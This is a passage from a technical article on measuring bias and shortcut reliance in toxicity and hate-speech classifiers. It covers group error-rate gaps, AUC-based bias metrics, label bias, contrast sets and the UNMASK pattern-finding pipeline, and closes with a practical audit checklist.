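which is 0.25 × 38, or 9.5 percentage points, in the example. The gap disappears if both groups use the cue equally often, or if the classifier ignores it.

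The overall false positive rate can hide this gap. If the first group writes a tenth of the harmless posts, the overall rate is only about 4.9%, close to the second group's, yet the first group receives 28% of the false flags.

The same calculation applies to topics. If the cue appears in 60% of harmless posts about religion and 1% of harmless posts about gardening, the false positive rates are 24.8% and 2.4%. One group can therefore have a higher false positive rate than another just because it writes more about religion.

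Unequal false negative rates usually affect the people hateful posts target, rather than the people who write them. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of hateful posts that contain a certain cue and 50% of those that don't. If the cue appears in 80% of attacks on one group but only 20% of attacks on another, the classifier misses 18% of attacks on the first group and 42% of attacks on the second. The same group can also face both false positives and false negatives. If its members use a reclaimed slur among themselves while their attackers use coded language, a classifier that relies on the slur will flag the members' posts and miss the attacks on them.

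### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold may not remove the gap. If it halved both rates in the first example, to 20% and 1%, the groups' false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and about 2%, and the first would still be 3.4 times the second. The classifier would also miss more hateful posts, because some of them score in the same range as the harmless posts it no longer flags.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that the balance between flagging harmless content and missing toxic content varied widely. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection of statements about minorities, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. On a collection of news-site comments, Google's text moderation service missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments but flagged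 58.4% of the harmless ones.

A service can have a low false negative rate, and so appear to protect a group well, because it flags almost everything. ToxiGen included 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It missed at most 15 toxic statements but wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

A company could instead set a separate threshold for each group or topic. This works if the classifier ranks toxic posts above harmless ones within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. The company must know which group a post belongs to, though, and no threshold can separate toxic posts from harmless ones in the same group that receive the same score.

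### Three AUC measures

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that distinguish these cases without requiring a threshold. For each identity, the measures compare comments that mention it (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background), regardless of who wrote them. Each measure is an AUC for a different combination of toxic and harmless comments.

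| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor separation among comments that mention the identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments that mention the identity score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments that mention the identity score too low, so misses are likely |

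Suppose two harmless comments that mention an identity score 0.50 and 0.65, and two toxic ones score 0.80 and 0.90. Among background comments, two harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20, and two toxic ones score 0.60 and 0.70. The subgroup AUC is 1, because both toxic comments in the subgroup score above both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the harmless subgroup comment at 0.65 scores above the toxic background comment at 0.60. No single threshold classifies all eight comments correctly, though separate thresholds for the two groups would.

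An early version of Perspective had the same problem. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.00, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Jigsaw trained a later version with additional harmless examples, and its BPSN AUC was 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in those under 100 characters, the length for which Jigsaw had added the most examples.

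All three AUCs can be high while a smaller shift in scores remains. In the later version, all three were at least 0.98 for "queer", but a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than another harmless sentence about 88% of the time. Borkan and colleagues calculated two other measures to detect such shifts. A shift of this size may cause no false positives at a well-chosen threshold, but it matters on a website where moderators read the highest-scoring comments first. The AUCs also don't give the error rates at the threshold a website actually uses, and they depend on reliable labels.

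### The same sentence about different groups

Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing groups' error rates also assumes that the posts about each group are equally hard to classify. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoided this assumption by using 421 HateCheck templates that are identical across seven groups. The researchers asked four recent language models from Chinese developers to classify every version.

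Gaps in false positives mostly shrank when the wording was the same across groups. On the full set of tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, its false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups. Eight of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that it flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests for only some groups.

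The original gap is still real for people who use reclaimed slurs. In the two-group calculation, the classifier treats identical posts identically, so a test with the same wording for both groups would find no gap. The first group's false positive rate is higher because its members write different posts. A test with identical sentences shows whether the name of the group affects the decision, but the errors people experience also depend on how they write. HateCheck's raw error rates do not measure the errors people experience either, because its developers chose the share of sentences with reclaimed slurs.

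Hy4 Preview still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. All four models had balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%, so this gap was hard to see in the overall scores.

Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labeled the same sentence hate speech when it was about trans people. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, as part of the instructions. The gap for women fell slightly in both models, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigrants, and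 Hy4's extra misses of hate against them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The word "women" affected these decisions, but the experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations. The models may have learned that complaints about women are usually personal, which would be a shortcut. Or they may have learned from people who apply a narrower definition of hate when the target is women.

### Five systems in eleven languages

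Sabadin and colleagues argue that judging messages by their wording causes both over-flagging and under-protection, because systems that do this flag harmless messages that resemble abuse and miss abuse in unfamiliar words. All three acknowledge that their ties to Tuteliq give them an interest in the field adopting this view.

To test existing systems, they extended their English comparison of a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models to ten more languages. They reasoned that a system that recognizes what messages do should rank implicit hate above harmless look-alikes in every language. They compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences. The two are comparable because balanced accuracy equals the AUC for a yes-or-no decision.

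In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. The table shows the guard models' AUCs in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
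| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the native speakers themselves had labeled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The result is consistent with a shared cause but does not establish one. A system may rank messages badly because it relies on surface words, or because it processes the language poorly in general. The look-alikes and the implicit hate were also not matched pairs of sentences. None of the five systems was built to judge messages by what they do, so the study cannot show that such a system would be fairer.

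For both systems, the balance between false positives and misses varied by language. In English, the word list made many errors of both kinds. In Arabic, where it recognized few words, it flagged only 4% of the look-alikes but missed all of the implicit hate. The toxicity classifier gave look-alikes a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The same threshold of 0.5 was therefore lenient in French, where the classifier missed 54% of the implicit hate, and strict in Portuguese, where it missed 25%. For both systems, languages with more false positives tended to have fewer misses, with rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73.

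The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and romanized Hindi. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in romanized Hindi. It also flagged only 20% of the harmless look-alikes there, its lowest rate in any language. If only false positives were counted, it would therefore seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

### Gaps produced by small samples

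Random variation alone produces a gap between the best-served and worst-served language, because that difference is never negative. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the average gap between the best and worst was 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases, it was still 4.6 points. Adding more languages widens the gap on average, because an extreme result becomes more likely.

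Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that other common measures of group gaps are also too high on average. For the variance of error rates across K groups, the expected measured value is

true variance + (1/K) · Σ σₖ²,

where σₖ² is the variance that random sampling adds to group k's measured rate. If the true rate is 10% in every group and each group has 100 cases, σₖ² is 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0009. The measured rates will therefore typically spread with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, although the groups do not differ.

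Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects the estimate. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds its own sampling variation, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. In a real income dataset, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

To test whether a gap between languages could be due to chance, Sabadin and colleagues also recommend randomly shuffling the outcomes among languages many times and comparing the actual gap with the shuffled gaps. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates differed by 68.6 points between English and romanized Hindi, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance.

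The same check weakens one of their own conclusions. They present Arabic as a language that suffers both failures, because PolyGuard flagged 69% of the Arabic look-alikes, its highest rate in any language, and missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. But PolyGuard's false positive rates differed by only 12.3 points across languages, less than the 12.6 expected by chance. There is good evidence that Arabic speakers get less protection, but only weak evidence that PolyGuard flags their harmless messages more often.

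A gap in error rates can be meaningless when one of the groups is very small. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. It wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify and 4 of 46 harmless English clips, a gap of 8 percentage points. One fewer mistake among the 12 would have eliminated the gap.

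The study found better evidence of unequal treatment before the classifier made any decision. The system keeps only 64 word pieces of each clip's speech and on-screen text. Vietnamese text splits into more pieces than English text, so the classifier receives a smaller share of it. The study did not find that this changed the decisions, but such a limit could create unequal errors even if the classifier had learned no shortcut.

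### When the labels are biased

So far, we have counted errors as if the labels were correct, but labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. This is label bias, and a classifier can reproduce it while agreeing with the labels perfectly. Under shortcut bias, the labels are equally accurate for both groups, but the classifier disagrees with them more often for one.

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers against writers' own reports of their moods rather than annotators' labels. They used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share their feelings and tag each post with their mood, and checked whether classifiers recognized these moods as positive or negative. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts than on women's.

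The team used a second dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events to test whether people had the same difficulty. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and tried to identify the emotion. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women.

A classifier that copied those annotators exactly would agree with them 100% of the time for both men and women, so comparing it with their labels would not show a gap between the two groups. Yet it would recognize 72.2% of men's emotions and 76.4% of women's. If men and women expressed an emotion equally often and the classifier had no false positives, the emotion would appear about 6% more common among women.

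Smirnov and colleagues suspect that biased labels cause the classifiers' errors, but their study does not establish this. The word lists had the same gap, although they do not learn from labeled posts. Men may also put less of what they feel into words, in which case more accurate labels would not help a classifier recognize their feelings. The mood tags are limited too, because they describe the author's mood, which the text may not express.

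Biased labels can make a growing gap between groups look smaller. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels for a program that outlines parts of pictures. When they raised corruption from 50% to 75% in a set of face photographs, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect". In such a case, reducing the measured gap could make the true gap larger.

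### Telling shortcut bias from label bias

To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of the target that does not depend on the annotators, such as the author's own report when the target is an emotion. They can then compare both the annotators' labels and the classifier's predictions with that record. The table makes this comparison for harmless posts by the two groups from the first calculation, with three different sets of annotator errors.

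| Case | Annotators' false positive rates (first group, second group) | Classifier's false positive rates (first group, second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut bias | 2%, 2% | 13.4%, 3.9% |
| Label bias | 13.4%, 3.9%, on the same posts as the classifier | 13.4%, 3.9% |
| Both | 8%, 3% | 13.4%, 3.9% |

Equal annotator errors across groups do not prove that the classifier uses a particular shortcut, since it may have seen too few examples from one group. Researchers can test a suspected cue by comparing the groups separately on posts with and without it. In the first calculation, both groups have a false positive rate of 40% with the cue and 2% without it, so the whole gap comes from how often each group uses the cue. If a gap remained within each set of posts, something else would also be contributing.

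For AI-written text, researchers can check labels against a record of each text's origin, so annotators' opinions cannot explain why some detectors flag essays by non-native writers more often. Toxicity has no such independent record, but researchers can give annotators more context, as in the experiment that told crowd workers a tweet's likely dialect, or recruit annotators who know the group's way of speaking. They can then see whether the labels change more for one group than for others.

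*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it. It recommends signal detection theory, a method from psychology, when an independent record exists. The method separates how well annotators distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones from how readily they call a post harmful. The usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate),

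where the hit rate is the share of harmful posts they catch, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose annotators catch 90% of harmful posts by one group and mislabel 20% of its harmless posts. For another group, the figures are 80% and 10%. d′ is about 2.1 for both groups, so the annotators distinguish harmful from harmless posts equally well but apply a lower threshold for calling the first group's posts harmful. Clearer instructions might correct that. A lower d′ for one group would instead suggest that the annotators understand its posts less well, and changing the threshold would not fix their labels.

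## Which tests show that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without being used by a classifier trained on that dataset, though researchers often confuse the two. Counting words is enough to show that a cue predicts the label, but showing that a classifier uses the cue requires running the classifier and measuring how its scores or errors depend on the cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT models on the same data with different random seeds, and some models relied on gender far more than others. Because the models shared the same data, no statistic about the data could have shown which ones relied on gender more.

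### Does the cue predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a simple test for single words. Suppose a word appears in n items, and a share p̂ of them have a certain label. If p₀ is the share to expect when the word makes no difference, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is how much p̂ typically varies through random sampling. If half of all comments are toxic, and a word appears in 400 comments, 300 of them toxic, then p̂ is 0.75 and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. This makes z 0.25/0.025 = 10, a value that chance alone would almost never produce.

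A word that appears in only four comments, three of them toxic, has the same 75% toxic share but a z of 1. A word that appears in 40,000 comments, 52.5% of them toxic, also has a z of 10, although it hardly changes the odds that a comment is toxic. So z measures how strong the evidence is that a word is linked to toxicity, while p̂ measures how strong that link is.

Among 28,000 words with no real link to the label, about 280 would pass a test with a 1% error rate. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the error rate by the number of words, which raises the required z to about 5. They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"), and many words passed. "For" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral". A ranking by p̂ alone would miss them because their association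 with the label is slight, but they appear often enough for the test to detect it.

The paper also models how biased collection creates such links. In the model, a collector draws from a balanced pool of comments. Whenever they draw a harmless comment with a certain word, they throw it back with probability r and draw again. The toxic share among collected comments with the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 75% if r is two thirds. Collecting more comments in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but no stronger, because z grows with the square root of n while the share stays at 75%. With 1,600 comments containing the word, z would be 20.

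### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task requiring an understanding of language, no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every word with a high z is an artifact of how people wrote or collected the data. They concede that a system meant to classify real reviews accurately would benefit from using "amazing", but their standard is for testing whether a machine understands language.

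In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this treats very different words alike. "Pizza" and "amazing" might both predict positive reviews, but a reviewer could easily dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine one using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

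Eisenstein also uses a toy language to show how strict the conditions are for no word to predict the label. Every review in this language has a subject, a plain or negated verb, and a good or bad adjective. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews say "is delicious" and 10% say "isn't disappointing", while 90% of negative reviews say "is disappointing" and 10% say "isn't delicious". Good adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, even without biased data collection. The verb and the adjective would both stop predicting the label only if people wrote "isn't disappointing" exactly as often as "is delicious" in positive reviews, and "isn't delicious" exactly as often as "is disappointing" in negative ones.

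For content classifiers, Eisenstein's view is more useful. "Idiot" and "gay" could both have a z of 10 in the same toxicity dataset. Replacing "idiot" with "engineer" often makes a comment harmless, while replacing "gay" with "tall" usually does not change its toxicity. The test would flag both words, so a person who understands the task has to decide which one is suspicious.

### Classifiers trained on part of the input

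Many cues are not single words. One way to look for them, described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), is to cut every training and test item down to a part that should not be enough to determine the label, train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training items, and test it on the reduced test set. The part could be an article's subject field, a picture's file header, or the second sentence of an SNLI pair.

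If a classifier is accurate without seeing information the task requires, the dataset must contain a pattern that lets it succeed without doing the task. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both, but on SNLI, a BERT classifier that saw only the second sentence was 70% accurate, compared with 88% for one that saw both.

Low accuracy from a classifier that sees only one sentence of a pair proves much less than high accuracy, because a shortcut may depend on both sentences. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence. When the first sentence contained code word A, the label was "follows" if the second contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F, and "neutral" if it contained D. They arranged the other code words so that a classifier gains nothing from seeing one sentence's code word but can get every label right from seeing both.

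They then looked for something similar in the real data by giving the classifier the second sentence and only the last noun of the first. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra noun is arguably useful to people too, although they consider it useless. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence was about a boy crying. People usually smile for cameras, so the noun makes a contradiction somewhat more likely.

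High accuracy from a classifier that sees only part of each item does not show that a classifier trained on whole items ignores the other part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. They picked SNLI pairs that a simpler classifier had labeled correctly, either from the second sentence alone or by counting words, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. For example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

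The full RoBERTa classifier was right on about 73% of these 300 rewritten pairs, down from 91% on ordinary pairs. A word-counting classifier was right on 16% of the rewritten pairs. RoBERTa therefore used the first sentence most of the time, but it was right on only 42% of the pairs where the rewriting changed the label from "neutral" to "follows". This contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%.

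A related test is to train the classifier on very few whole items. If a few hundred articles are enough to separate true news from false, as they nearly were in the ISOT corpus, the classifier must be using a simple, common cue. That cue may still be a good one, so quick learning is only a reason to look more closely. A classifier that needs many more examples may also be using a shortcut.

### Minimal edits

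A minimal edit changes one cue in an item and leaves everything else as it was. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the edit should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, in which it should be just enough to change it. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives these scores:

| Sentence | With "tall" | With "gay" |
|---|---|---|
| My ___ neighbor lent me a ladder | 0.05 | 0.45 |
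| My ___ neighbor is vermin | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all four sentences correctly, but "gay" raises the score of the harmless sentence by 0.40, enough to push a slightly more negative sentence over the threshold. Counting only wrong labels would miss this effect, so it is better to record the scores.

If the score changes, the classifier's output depends on the edited word. An unchanged score shows only that the edit had no effect in those sentences. The classifier may still respond to the same word in other sentences or to another word for the same group.

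An edit can also change the true label. Calling a tall neighbor vermin is an insult, but calling a gay neighbor vermin may be hate speech, so a hate speech classifier should score the two differently. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) explain when to expect such a change, using a word's necessity (how likely the label is to change if something else replaces the word) and its sufficiency (how likely adding the word is to produce the label). A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, and many insults are similar. Removing "idiot" often makes a comment harmless, but adding it does not always make one toxic, as in "I felt like an idiot".

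Replacing a cue is a fair test when the cue shouldn't affect the label, as with a director's name. But removing a word like "not" should often change even a perfect classifier's answer. For such words, the test must keep the word and change what surrounds it, for instance by comparing a slur in an attack with the same slur in a complaint about the attack. The two sentences will also differ in other ways, so a classifier may fail because it misunderstands the new wording, not because it relies on the slur.

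Unnatural inputs can also make a test misleading. Gardner and colleagues gave classifiers single words as input. A classifier trained on SNLI gave the expected label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. They warn that the classifier may treat the same words differently in a sentence. Deleting a word can also leave a broken sentence, which may itself change the score. To check for this, testers can make an equally awkward edit elsewhere in the sentence and compare the scores.

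### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned sensitivity tests into a standard procedure. People who know a dataset well make small changes to its test items that usually reverse the correct label. They do this without looking at any classifier's answers, so that the edits do not target one classifier's weaknesses. An edit took one to three minutes for most of the ten datasets in the study, so 1,000 edits took roughly a week of work.

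For one dataset, the researchers edited 488 film reviews from IMDb, changing, for example, a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one and a failure to connect with the audience to a deep connection. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. The researchers also tested themselves on at least 100 pairs that others on the team had edited and scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were no harder for people.

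The drop of nearly ten points shows that BERT relied partly on words that the edits left unchanged, but not which words. This reliance was limited, because if BERT had ignored the edits completely, it would have been right only on the roughly 6% of reviews it had originally got wrong.

Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot prove that a classifier has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. If every edit reverses the label, a classifier that overreacts to small changes can score well. Including edits that should leave the label unchanged guards against this.

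### Functional tests

Functional tests such as *HateCheck* use newly written sentences instead of edited ones, so they can cover cues that are rare in collected data, such as reclaimed slurs.

Labeling harmless sentences correctly is informative only if the classifier also catches hateful sentences that contain the same words. A failed test shows that the classifier lacks an ability, but the cause may be a shortcut, a badly placed threshold or a kind of sentence that was missing from its training data.

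Joshi and colleagues show that the result of a shortcut test can depend heavily on which sentences it uses. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI, a collection similar to SNLI but with more varied text, and tested whether it treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. In HANS, a set of template sentences, both sentences of a pair use the same words. When the second did not follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 56.2% of the time. On MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appeared in the first, it was right 93.6% of the time. BERT was right 12.9% of the time on those HANS pairs and 82.5% of the time on the MNLI pairs.

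The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so part of the failure may not come from relying on shared words. The HANS result therefore probably overstates the problem in ordinary text. The MNLI result may understate it, because the MNLI pairs may contain other shortcuts that point to the right answer, such as a "not" in the second sentence.

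### Leaving out a source, topic or period

Unlike edits and functional tests, leaving out part of the data does not require anyone to suspect a cue in advance. The developer trains the classifier without one source, topic or period and tests it on the missing part. Any cue that worked only because the training and test items shared a source, topic or period should then stop helping. When Fomin left out whole datasets of prompts, false alarms on harmless emails rose sharply.

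A classifier that passes has learned a cue that also works on the held-out data, but that cue can still be a shortcut, as with the Reuters house style in Verma's test on new topics. A test on later articles from the same outlets has the same limitation.

A failure can have causes other than a shortcut. If toxic comments are rarer in the missing part, precision and F1 can fall even though the classifier classifies each kind of comment exactly as before. As in Verma's test, it helps to compare measures that do not depend on class proportions, such as false positive rates, false negative rates and AUCs.

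The missing part may also be harder to classify or contain a kind of abuse that appears nowhere else. To check, the developer can train a second classifier on some items from the missing part and test it on the rest. If the second classifier also does badly, the items are probably hard to classify. If it does well, the original classifier lacked something it could have learned from the missing part. That could be a new kind of abuse or the new source's own shortcuts, and the developer has to examine the errors to find out which.

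### UNMASK, an automated pipeline

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both finding patterns in the data and testing whether a classifier uses them. Its pipeline gives the language model GPT-4o batches of 40 training examples, with their labels removed, and asks for superficial patterns. GPT-4o describes each pattern and writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the code might check whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never". Later steps can all apply exactly the same definition by running this code.

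For a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. After merging duplicates and discarding faulty code, the pipeline had 172 left. It tested these on 70% of the sample and repeated the test on the other 30%. To pass, a pattern had to be statistically significant both times, after a correction for the number of tests, and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. Two further filters removed patterns that appeared in nearly every example of a label or predicted the label poorly. The pipeline kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

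It then tested whether particular classifiers relied on these patterns. For a quick screening, it used examples that contained a pattern but had a different label from the one the pattern suggests. A classifier that relies on the pattern should often give the suggested label anyway. All ten patterns passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.

Screening cannot rule out that some other property of those examples misled the classifier, so the pipeline also made edits. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without being told what it should be. For each accepted edit, the pipeline calculated

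Δp = p(suggested label | edited text) − p(suggested label | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability. It counted a pattern as used if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The average changes appear to be those for BERT.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Pairs tested | Used by |
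|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
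| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, although both were trained on the same data. This is direct evidence that a dataset's statistics do not determine what a classifier learns.

The last row is only weak evidence that a pattern can have a high odds ratio without any classifier using it, though Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. The average change was nearly as large as for negation, but there were only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. They calculate that a test with so few pairs had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

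### Insults, identity terms and repair

The pipeline also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Six contained names of religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked. Both classifiers used all ten patterns. For instance, removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points.

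The largest effect, 67 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". The paper also lists this pattern as spurious, but a toxicity classifier should respond to insults. The pipeline showed that the classifiers depended on these words, but it did not show that this dependence was a fault.

The effect sizes are also uncertain. When a comment contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the 43 points for religious words may include the effect of removing an insult from the same comment. When GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. A reviewer read 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label.

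In film reviews, the pipeline found words such as "terrible" and "excellent" that predicted the label well, but removing them while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the edits separate genuine cues from shortcuts. The insults are a counterexample because they passed the test despite being a genuine cue for toxicity. The film result does show that BERT could still recognize the sentiment when the writer expressed it in other words.

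To repair the classifiers, the researchers used the same code to sort the training data by pattern and label, then retrained the last layer of each classifier on equal numbers of examples from each group. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of the eight identities. The lowest of these 16 figures rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used hand-labeled identities had reached 70.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

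Checking the patterns by editing contributed little to this result. Leaving out the one pattern that had failed the stricter test raised BERT's figure from 70.7% to 71.8%, which is less than the variation between training runs. The best repair method also depended on the task. On MNLI, the same retraining did not help, but giving less weight to examples that a pattern-only model can already solve raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65%.

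The pipeline can find only patterns that a line of code can express. This usually excludes topic, tone and writing style, which account for much of what identifies a text's publisher or the language model that wrote it. Removing a pattern also inevitably changes other things in the sentence, so Δp measures the effect of the whole edit rather than of the pattern alone.

### Earlier automatic searches

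Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, compared sentences already in the data instead of writing edited versions. For each word that strongly predicts a label, they searched for a sentence with nearly the same context but a different word in its place. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters to the sentiment. The name "Spielberg" seems not to matter, because "under the direction of Spielberg" and "under the direction of Kevin" both came from positive reviews.

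Because close matches are often unavailable, they trained a second classifier to label words as genuine or spurious, using several measures of match quality and label difference. It needed 200 to 300 hand-labeled words and reached AUCs between 0.66 and 0.82 on two sentiment and two toxicity datasets. At the lower end of that range, a person would still have to check most of its labels.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find shortcuts without hand-labeled words. The method lists the words to which a classifier gives the most attention, then compares the lists across datasets. "Spielberg" matters for film reviews but not for restaurant reviews, while "good" matters for both. "Delicious" also matters for only one of them, even though it is a real sign of a positive review, so the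 method adds a check with synonyms. If accuracy changes when a synonym replaces the word, the word is treated as a shortcut. One replacement turned "keep bread I made fresh" into "keep loaf I made fresh", and such unnatural wording can change a score even when the original word is not a shortcut.

Comparing datasets does not reveal a shortcut that both contain, which may happen when researchers collect them in the same way. *UNMASK* needs no second dataset and can find patterns that involve sentence length or combinations of words. A search for the ten most predictive single words in CivilComments returned only insults and none of the eight identities. With the same retraining of the last layer, those words raised BERT's lowest accuracy only to 64.8%. But with a different repair method, the lowest accuracy was 69.3% using those words and 66.0% using the patterns from *UNMASK*, so a more elaborate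 search does not always produce a better classifier.

### Where to start with one classifier and little time

The cheapest useful test is often to look at the classifier's mistakes where people will use it, because those mistakes matter whatever their cause. Someone checking a toxicity classifier could proceed in this order:

1. Read and label 200 random comments that the classifier flagged on the actual platform. This estimates the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points, and the false alarms suggest which cues to suspect. A sample of unflagged comments with similar subjects can reveal misses.
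2. If the training data is available, check whether each class came from different sources, and train a simple classifier on the source, length or format alone. Then calculate z for every word, and mark the words with a high z that should not affect the label.
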